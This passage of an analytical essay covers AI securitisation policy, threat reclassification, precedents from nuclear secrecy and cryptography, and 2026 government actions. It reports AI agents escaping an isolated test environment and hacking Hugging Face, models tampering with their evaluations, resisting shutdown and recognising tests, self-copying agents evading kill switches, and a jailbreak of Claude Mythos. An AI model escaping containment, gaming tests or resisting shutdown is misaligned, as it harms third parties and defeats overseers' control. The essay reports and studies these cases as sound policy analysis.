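Framing AI as a danger to humanity carries its own risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a security policy on behalf of humanity would safeguard humanity or merely globalise power. If an emergency covers the whole world, no outside authority can declare it over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from developing catastrophic technologies, but a government could use the same surveillance against its opponents. These risks give the critics a reason to prefer ordinary politics wherever it is sufficient.

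### Predictions and race language

Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025) responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean any shift of AI, or decisions about it, from civilian to national security circles. He worries that so many people treat this shift as certain. When prominent companies and think tanks predict it, others adjust in advance, which helps make the prediction come true. Researchers recast their proposals in security terms, funders follow, and most of the advice officials receive already assumes a leading role for the security services.

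Many of the people who predict securitisation would gain from it. Newcomers would find it hard to displace a leading developer with close ties to the government. Defence contractors would get long contracts. Safety advocates might win over Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product but would want a strategic weapon to be reliable. Leicht saw little sign at the time that securitisation was unavoidable. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

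Forecasters can have a motive and still be right, and an accurate forecast would look much like a self-fulfilling one. The difference lies in what officials respond to. If they act after a theft, an attack or a dangerous test result, the forecast was probably just accurate. If they act because everyone expects them to, that supports Leicht's argument. His claim that securitisation is irreversible is less convincing. The US government ended its bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015, which shows that governments can give up some emergency powers, although it took fourteen years and a leak.

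Race language can also weaken the rules that would make AI safer. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a government's decision to postpone safety rules so that it can win the race first and fix problems later. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, describing its requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. In a single submission to the government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state rules.

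Abiri finds a narrower version of the pattern in China. The government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept its controls on political content. When either country relaxes its rules, the other gains an argument for relaxing its own further. The pattern also weakens international agreements. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, governments praised cooperation on the risks of advanced AI but firmly committed only to meeting again.

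It is hard to tell how much of this the race language caused. Companies would dislike regulation even without China, and Chinese officials had economic reasons to regulate their own industry lightly. Security language also does not always weaken rules. Biden's order invoked national security and required developers of large models to report their training and test results. Security language gives officials a reason to regulate when they warn that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a reason not to when they warn that China is catching up.

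Abiri's main objection to the bargain is that AI leads do not last. On a public ranking in which users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. CAISI's hacking tests showed that this figure makes the gap look smaller than it is. But a lead of several months is short, and giving up safety rules for it makes sense only if those months are worth a great deal.

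Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead in AI could become decisive once a system can do AI research. Abiri expects a rival to have the same dangerous capability soon afterwards. Past gaps between rivals cannot settle this, because most date from years when people did nearly all AI research. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument also requires that safety rules would take away a substantial part of the lead. Abiri replies that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, but much of the evidence comes from environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

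### Who has the means to act

Supporters of the national framing can accept much of this and still argue that some of the work requires a state. A company cannot arrest a spy, read a foreign intelligence service's messages or stop another state's project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour ordinary regulation, yet they accept that one state can usually act sooner than a group of states can agree. One state's measures may also protect everyone. If the American government made companies guard their model weights against China, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

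Leicht expects the security benefits to be modest. He observed that China was catching up quickly with many American military technologies, while the United States still led in AI, which it had left to private companies. This is a fair point about speed, but it does not answer the worry about theft, because an inventive company can still have poor security.

Security agencies could vet staff, warn companies about intrusions and test models for dangerous abilities under ordinary law, without taking over. Aircraft and drug manufacturers already have to report test results to the state, and that did not require declaring an emergency. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that compulsory registration and control of every model above some level of capability would probably require securitisation first.

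Treating AI as a security matter brings in the habits of national defence, a problem Wæver also saw in treating pollution that way. Secrecy, for example, would make it harder for outside experts to challenge the security agencies' judgement. An agency that starts by protecting an American model from Chinese spies will naturally see the model as an asset. It will also have to find out what the model can do, and the results may give it reason to fear the model itself.

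## Reclassification: how an AI system comes to be treated as a threat

Reclassification occurs when a security establishment that has treated an AI system as an asset begins to treat it, wholly or partly, as a threat. It can happen without securitisation, because an agency can change its own procedures without persuading a legislature or using emergency powers. One sign of reclassification is that responsibility for the system moves from procurement officers to counter-intelligence officers and incident responders. If the change is only partial, both groups may work on the same model.

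### Four possible threats

Suppose a new American model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. One official might fear that China will build or steal an equivalent, and another might fear that criminals or terrorists will get access to this one. A third might think the company that built it is careless. A fourth might worry that the model will attack something on its own while carrying out an unrelated task.

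A government can respond to a rival state's AI with familiar tools, such as export controls, counter-intelligence, threats and negotiation. The rival's AI gives an agency little reason to reclassify its own country's systems as threats, because the obvious response to a rival's model is to build a better one.

Criminals and terrorists are harder to find and bargain with than states, so governments try to keep dangerous abilities away from them. Governments can require customer checks, model safeguards and faster patching of vulnerable software. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers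 and government testing institutes now regard a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

If the problem is the company behind an AI system, the state can inspect it, make it liable for damage, impose security standards or take it over. An article in The National Interest (2026) treated the company as the problem after OpenAI's agents broke into another company while cheating on a test. It described OpenAI's failure to take responsibility as more alarming than the break-in.

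Finally, the system itself may cause harm without anyone directing it. Governments cannot arrest or fine a model, so they need ways to contain, monitor and shut down the system, and plans in case those fail. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends comprehensive emergency protocols of this kind.

Measures against one of these threats may do nothing about another. Vetting a company's staff for links to Chinese intelligence will not stop an agent from breaking out of a test, and a paying customer can still commit fraud even if the test environment is perfectly isolated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether any proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor.

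### Capability, intent and control

Security analysts often summarise a threat with a formula, which the Federation also uses:

Threat = Intent × Capability

The terms are multiplied, so the threat is zero if either term is zero. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but nobody in Washington prepares for a British attack, because Britain does not intend to launch one.

The formula suits a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang that becomes more capable by using AI. It is less clear what counts as intent when an AI system acts by itself, so the Federation considers control alongside capability and intent. It points out that a powerful system that escapes weak oversight may become a threat in its own right, whereas analysts would normally count weak oversight as a vulnerability that someone else might exploit.

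In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, takes an example from the film *The Hunt for Red October*. A Soviet submarine fires a torpedo with its safety devices switched off. The torpedo misses its target, homes in on the nearest large source of sound and destroys the submarine that launched it. It has no intent to harm the crew, but it does so by doing exactly what its designers programmed it to do.

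Instead of judging a system's intent, an agency can measure how often the system attempts something harmful when it has the chance. If a system attempts a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks and monitoring stops 99% of the attempts, one task in a million ends in a forbidden action. An agency that runs ten million tasks a year should expect about ten forbidden actions, and the system's capability determines how much damage each one does.

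This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the agent attempts forbidden actions equally often whether or not anyone is watching. *Converging Risks* notes that threat actors adapt to defences and that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. If an agent misbehaves mainly where monitoring is weakest, many more than ten attempts could succeed. Something like intent matters here because the defender faces an opponent that, unlike a torpedo, works around obstacles.

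Some researchers expect such behaviour from capable systems with almost any goal, because avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, which they call convergent instrumental goals, help with most goals. In experiments, models have tampered with their own evaluations and resisted being switched off. The Federation also reports critics' reply that many of the experiments used artificial settings or instructions that encouraged the bad behaviour. A model that behaves this way in a laboratory may not do so unprompted in ordinary use. The case of OpenAI's agents weakens this reply somewhat, since they were supposed to stay off the internet entirely, but they too were being tested, specifically on hacking.

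An agency therefore need not determine whether a system has intentions before treating it as a threat. Intent matters more when the agency chooses a response, because the prospect of punishment deters only an actor that takes it into account, and a monitor that catches random errors may miss deliberate evasion.

### How the change can happen

An AI model may endanger the state's own secrets. Intelligence agencies use much of the same commercial software as everyone else, and some keep the flaws they find secret so they can exploit them against foreign targets. When a company's new model turns out to be good at finding flaws, an agency will test it on its own networks. If the model gets in, the agency has to assume that anyone else with access could do the same, and will want a say in who gets it. Other defenders may also use the model to repair flaws that the agency was exploiting. The Center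 for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AI had historically helped defenders more than attackers but that future models could reverse this (CNAS, 2025).

An incident leads to reclassification only after several steps. Investigators first have to establish that an AI system carried out the attack without instructions. Someone with authority then has to blame the system, rather than the people who set it up, and change how the agency handles similar systems. The process can stop at any of these steps. The National Interest complained that barely anyone had treated the break-in by OpenAI's agents as a scandal, but it criticised OpenAI rather than the agents.

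A new legal duty can also lead officials to treat an AI system as a threat, even without a dramatic event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) connect policymakers' growing attention to loss of control with a Californian law, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's AI Act. Officials who have to look for loss of control need definitions, thresholds and regular reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale on which Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. It borrows from "indications and warning", the method intelligence analysts use to watch for signs of a coming attack. An analyst who rates models on such a scale already treats them as possible threats, even if every model gets the lowest rating. The analyst's office also has an interest in finding something to report. But the Institute expects loss of control to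 develop gradually, and without such an office there may be nobody whose job is to notice it.

The most direct route to reclassification is a failure of the state's own AI. A government agency gives an AI agent broad access because the agent is of little use without it. The agent then does something nobody ordered, and its operators notice too late or cannot undo it. Security staff already classify trusted employees who misuse their access as insider threats, and they could classify the agent the same way without adopting any theory of superintelligence.

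In December 2026, three CNAS analysts reported that an inaccurate intelligence report written by AI had nearly led the American military to board a Chinese vessel by mistake, according to EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn*. The AI produced a wrong report and people believed it, which could have started a crisis but was not a loss of control. Agencies know how to respond to bad intelligence. The analysts also gave a more worrying example, in which an AI trained to run long, covert cyber operations might escape American control. The methods that hide it from foreign defenders could also hide it from its owners.

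### What holds agencies back

Dependence is one obstacle, because withdrawing a model that analysts, programmers and network defenders rely on causes an immediate and certain loss, while the harm from keeping it is uncertain. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that called for American security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while also securing it. European governments have the added problem of depending on foreign companies. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urges the EU to reduce its reliance on American models and to invest in AI defences. These aims may conflict for some years, because the strongest models for defence are American.

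President Donald Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave the government 30 days to review the most capable models before release, but only if the developer agreed. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the short, voluntary review to a fear that heavier regulation would hold the United States back in its race with China.

Companies have a motive to play down a model's dangers, because they lose revenue while it is off the market, and the means to do so, because they have much of the evidence about what it can do. *Converging Risks* points out that outsiders cannot easily check claims about AI, so companies seeking investment may also overstate a system's abilities. An official who remembers the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before 2003 has good reason to ask for more evidence than a developer's warning.

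These pressures protect some possible targets more than others. Fear of China discourages limits on American companies but encourages measures against Chinese spies. Companies dislike delays but may welcome the government's help in catching thieves. A security establishment is therefore likely to act first against foreign theft and criminal misuse, and only later to treat the AI system itself as the threat. Serious damage from an agency's own AI agent could change that order.

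### Restricted data and cryptography

The United States has twice claimed control over knowledge that civilians could produce for themselves. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it, whoever discovers it. The Act also barred private ownership of fissile material.

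The system worked best where the state already controlled the people and the material. It came too late to stop wartime Soviet spying, and it cut off Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb and then developed its own. In 1954 Congress let private companies into nuclear power because the government's complete monopoly was holding the industry back. Secrecy failed again in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The category still has legal force, however. In 2001 the Department of Energy used it to classify a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers.

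This precedent suggests that a state could declare some AI knowledge secret from the moment it is created. On its face, the definition of restricted data already covers an accurate bomb design that a chatbot works out from published physics. Congress could extend the idea to model weights or the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which few people hold and companies can guard. Secrecy would work much less well for training methods, which thousands of researchers know and Chinese developers publish. The American government owned nearly everything it wanted to keep secret in 1946, but today it would have to take such material from companies. Allies who lost access would have a reason to build their own systems, just as Britain built its own bomb.

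Cryptography is a closer match for a technology that an agency both needs and fears. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so strong codes helped with the first task and hindered the second. American law classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. This mattered little while governments were almost the only users. But in 1976 two academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The following year an NSA employee warned the organisers of a conference that publishing such research could break the arms export rules, but the researchers presented their work anyway.

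The controls became harder to defend as the internet grew. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The government did not restrict printed books as it did software, so supporters published PGP's source code as a book and people overseas scanned it. Software companies had to sell deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers, and in 1995 a French student broke one of these codes in about a week. President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and the government lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. By then online shopping and banking depended on strong encryption, and some courts had ruled that source code was protected speech.

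If AI follows the same course, security agencies will gradually lose control of any model whose weights are public. Businesses that depend on AI will lobby against restrictions, and weakened export versions will lose sales to Chinese competitors. But if a model's weights are private, its owner can cut off access overnight, by choice or on government orders. Nobody could do that with PGP. AI chips, like uranium, are physical goods, and very few companies make them. The two precedents suggest that control over chips and hosted models will last longer than control over ideas.

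### CNAS's case and the objection from ordinary security

In their December commentary, *Preparing for AI as a Threat Actor*, the CNAS analysts Maria Dooling, Ben Hayum and Paul Scharre want the American government to prepare for AI that does serious harm without human direction, as well as for foreign governments and criminals who use AI. Besides OpenAI's agents, they cite reported escapes at the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, and an agent at Britain's AI Security Institute that attempted an unauthorised cyberattack. They conclude from this range of cases that leading institutions around the world are structurally unable to control their systems.

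The analysts trace part of the problem to training. A model that learns to solve tasks may also learn to deceive and hack, because doing so sometimes solves the task. Incidents are also hard to investigate. METR, an independent evaluator, used the model involved in the OpenAI incident to analyse records of the incident, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The analysts also warn that a model could escape before its release or copy its own weights to other computers. Nobody can force users of an open-weight model to keep its safeguards.

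An escape would matter most if nobody could reverse it. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* had already described a "pathway to irreversible loss of control". Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop. An agent of the second kind might earn money, rent computers and start a new copy whenever someone shut one down, and it would have no owner to arrest or fine.

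The December commentary proposes that Congress give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, legal authority to evaluate models before release, and that the FBI set up a unit to detect and stop uncontrolled AI. The Commerce Department would work with companies to identify computers around the world that a self-copying AI could use. Services popular with AI agents would have to verify that their customers are human or have a known human behind them. The commentary also recommends that the NSA use the best models to find weaknesses in government networks.

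Many security professionals think established methods are enough, including several interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026). Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the American cyber defence agency CISA, listed methods such as monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and survive in the wild, because they need machines found only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work, persist or escape the police.

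Figures on actual attacks give them some support. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites an 89% rise between 2024 and 2025 in attacks by adversaries using AI, but adds that most relied on existing methods. AI made the attackers faster and cut their costs. Even CNAS, in its *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), accepted that many security questions about agents are old, though it thought agents also raise new ones.

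Tait's argument is persuasive about the largest models, which cannot hide on home computers, but it does not cover every way an agent could survive. The essay *On the Loose* describes swarms that use models from several providers at once and spread across dozens of cloud companies. Such a swarm would not need to steal weights. It could keep paying for access or run open-weight models on rented machines. *On the Loose* adds that some people, including wealthy ones, say they intend to release such agents. Martin's question still applies, and it applies equally to the CNAS analysts' view that a serious threat could be months away. A swarm has to pay for models and machines, and its payments and accounts leave traces that investigators can follow.

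Ordinary practice would probably have prevented some of the incidents. OpenAI's agents got out through a weakness in an environment that was meant to be isolated, and isolating dangerous software is an old technique. But OpenAI had the money and expertise to isolate them properly and still failed. Hartman accepts that good controls somewhat reduce capability and speed, which a company in a race may be unwilling to give up. If the objection is right, the company is the main problem and the government should make it follow known rules.

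The FBI unit and the survey of the world's computers are worth having only if agents can keep running despite their owners' attempts to stop them. None of the incidents, as EconoTimes describes them, shows that agents can do this. The incidents justify war games and better tests, which are cheap and would be useful whether or not agents have this ability, but they are weaker evidence that AI is already an independent actor comparable to a hostile state.

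### Claude Mythos as a tool and a danger

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a good test of what reclassification means because its ability to find and exploit software flaws makes it both useful and dangerous. It does this better than earlier models did. Small Wars Journal reports that on 7 April 2026 Mythos prompted an urgent meeting between the heads of American banks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell. Anthropic had held back general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access so they could repair their systems first.

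According to Hersman, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards, on 12 June. It did so in response to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak worked only in narrow circumstances. The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June.

The model's hacking ability had presumably not disappeared in those eighteen days. A jailbreak matters because it lets outsiders misuse a model, and the takedown implied that officials did not trust Anthropic to handle the problem alone. Both concerns apply even if the model never acts on its own. Only a week earlier, the government had told its agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. It was treating Mythos as an asset when approved users had it and a threat when others did. A claim that an agency has reclassified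 a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose use of the model, or which behaviour, the agency fears.

Hersman, a former Pentagon official responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction, blames the improvised response on a lack of shared facts. Companies know what their models can do and which users behave suspiciously, while intelligence agencies know which states and terrorists are seeking biological or nuclear weapons, but much of the agencies' information is highly classified. Hersman expects biology to cause the next crisis, noting that by 2025 leading models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one knowledge test.

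Her remedy is an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which security-cleared government and company staff would exchange such information. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk requests and new capabilities, but not identifiable user records. The government would share intelligence and run classified tests of the models. The centre would begin with biological risks and model its legal safeguards partly on those of the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence on terrorism from different agencies.

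The proposal suits misuse by states and terrorists, where the government and companies each hold part of the evidence. It would help less with an AI agent acting without direction, since intelligence on foreign weapons programmes reveals little about that. It also creates a difficulty when the company itself is at fault. To persuade companies to take part, Hersman would bar the government from using what they share for regulatory punishment or law enforcement. Officials who learned from a company's own report that it had been reckless would therefore need other evidence before they could penalise it.

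## What security agencies did about AI in 2026

Hersman called the American response to Mythos improvised, and the description fits much of what the government did about AI in 2026. Congress passed no law on the most advanced models, while officials relied on a contract dispute, private requests and one striking public warning. Much of this happened in private, so official documents confirm only part of the account and the rest comes from anonymous sources.

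### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first confrontation began when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon had been using Claude on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision.

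On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that label mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to spy on or sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force while it considered the case.

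Hegseth called the company a danger, but the Pentagon valued Claude enough to insist on using it in more ways, so it is unlikely to have feared the model itself. The measure was exceptional because officials used a defence meant for foreign infiltration on an American firm. It does badly on the fourth test of the checklist, which asks whether officials justify a change by the threat they declared, because that threat was a pretext if Judge Lin was right.

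The military kept using AI in combat. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In June, three months after the strike, the presidential memorandum on AI directed security agencies to adopt the technology faster.

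### Review before release

Trump's order of 2 June made pre-release review voluntary. Ten days later, officials forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable 5 offline, so government policy never relied on voluntary review alone.

There may have been more such cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but does not name the models or the sources. The June takedown makes the report more plausible, but does not show that the NSA has a regular procedure, because the government was reacting to a jailbreak in a model that was already available.

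A company can find it hard to refuse an informal request from an agency whose goodwill it needs. If VandeHei is right, the NSA has some of the power of a licensing authority without a statute, published standards or a right of appeal. Secrecy has an advantage, since announcing why a model failed a review could show a rival what to look for. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA holds all companies to the same standard, or whether the delays make anyone safer.

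### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no connection to the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were trying to do well on the test and treated the limits of the environment as another obstacle.

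Politis' *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Cypriot commentary that reports the story second-hand, describes two new GPT models and an agent that spent several days on the internet before anyone noticed. It adds that the people who detected the attack reportedly used a Chinese AI tool. OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

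This was the year's clearest case of AI causing harm without human direction, and American officials did surprisingly little about it in public. Politis reports, tentatively, that the security agencies were concerned and that the Senate Intelligence Committee was preparing to reassess how to deal with autonomous AI. The most visible American response came from industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 technology and financial companies asked business leaders to make defence against AI-enabled hacking an immediate priority. The signatories expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and wanted companies to fix old weaknesses while defenders still had an advantage.

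Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December because both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests.

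The Commission is treating the escapes as a possible failure by the developers, as it might treat a chemical company after a leak. It is acting under an existing law and has declared no emergency. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Europe has politicised the issue but not securitised it. Politis takes the more dramatic view that autonomous software could soon make state-centred security rules obsolete. But the developer in this case is an identifiable company with a turnover that the Commission can fine. Existing rules would be much harder to enforce against an agent with no owner.

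#### Bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties.

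Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", the clearest securitising language any of these politicians has used. But one senator cannot order a ban, so his statement is still a request in Floyd's sense, and none of the bills has become law.

### The encryption episode

An American security agency took its strongest reported action against AI research in the autumn, and the research was in mathematics.

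When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a network that other people can read. They rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, the older method, multiplies two huge prime numbers, which are hard to recover from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the default in modern browsers and phones, starts from a point on a curve and repeats an operation a secret number of times. An eavesdropper can see the first and last points but cannot easily work out the number of repetitions. Nobody has proved that either calculation is hard to reverse, but people trust both methods because decades of attempts to find a quick way have failed.

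Mathematicians already knew that a large quantum computer could solve both problems. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore published "post-quantum" methods that rest on different mathematics. In June 2026 Trump signed an order to speed up the switch, which most organisations thought they had years to make.

#### What the companies found

VandeHei reports that in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects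 the internet. The two companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed.

They did not name the methods affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the clues. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from which methods the NSA wanted replaced that common 256-bit elliptic curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in a special sense.

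The best published attack on P-256 needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 11 billion years on a machine that did 10²¹ steps a second. If a new method cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken because it no longer gave the protection it was designed to give, but the same machine would still need about 40 years to find one key. The 2¹⁰⁰ figure is invented, since the real size of the attack is secret. The example shows how the companies could have found a serious weakness without anyone being able to read a bank's traffic, and why a further improvement would be worrying.

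Some of the public alarm came from confusing these findings with different research. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against the new post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the standards and that reviewers saw no danger to current data. Anthropic and OpenAI say their secret findings are unrelated to this research and leave the post-quantum standards intact.

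#### The public warning

On 2 December the US government gave two messages that were hard to reconcile. The NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also issued its own notice, in which it described the same discoveries as "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

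The difference may come from the intended readers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA addressed its notice to the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, and told them to find and remove several encryption methods. A foreign intelligence service can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once it has a better attack. A bank customer's password will be out of date by then, but a secret agent's name may still be useful. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, likewise called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

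Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch to post-quantum cryptography in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Prince wrote, "Do not ignore this" (quoted in Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*). Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (interviewed in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

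Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply. By Saturday 5 December the government was trying to reduce the alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes coordinated statements by the administration and the two AI companies, and quotes an American official telling people they did not need to hoard food. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

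Officials who want to securitise an issue usually stress the danger in public so that people will accept unusual measures. In this case they reassured the public while reportedly taking unusual measures in private. This fits the Paris School's picture of security professionals at work better than the Copenhagen School's picture of a leader addressing an audience.

#### The reported pause

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's reportedly almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, but is unsure whether every company complied.

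The NSA has reportedly proposed further rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, make it harder for commercial users to use AI to look for weaknesses, and give the NSA a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for people who work on its own secrets, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would be the tightest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the export controls of the 1990s.

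The case for a pause is largely that the research could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and build on it, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A new attack on encryption might fit in a short paper, which would be easier to steal than a model's weights and could be understood without a data centre. Withholding publication would not remove this danger, but pausing the research would leave nothing new to steal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's authority, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

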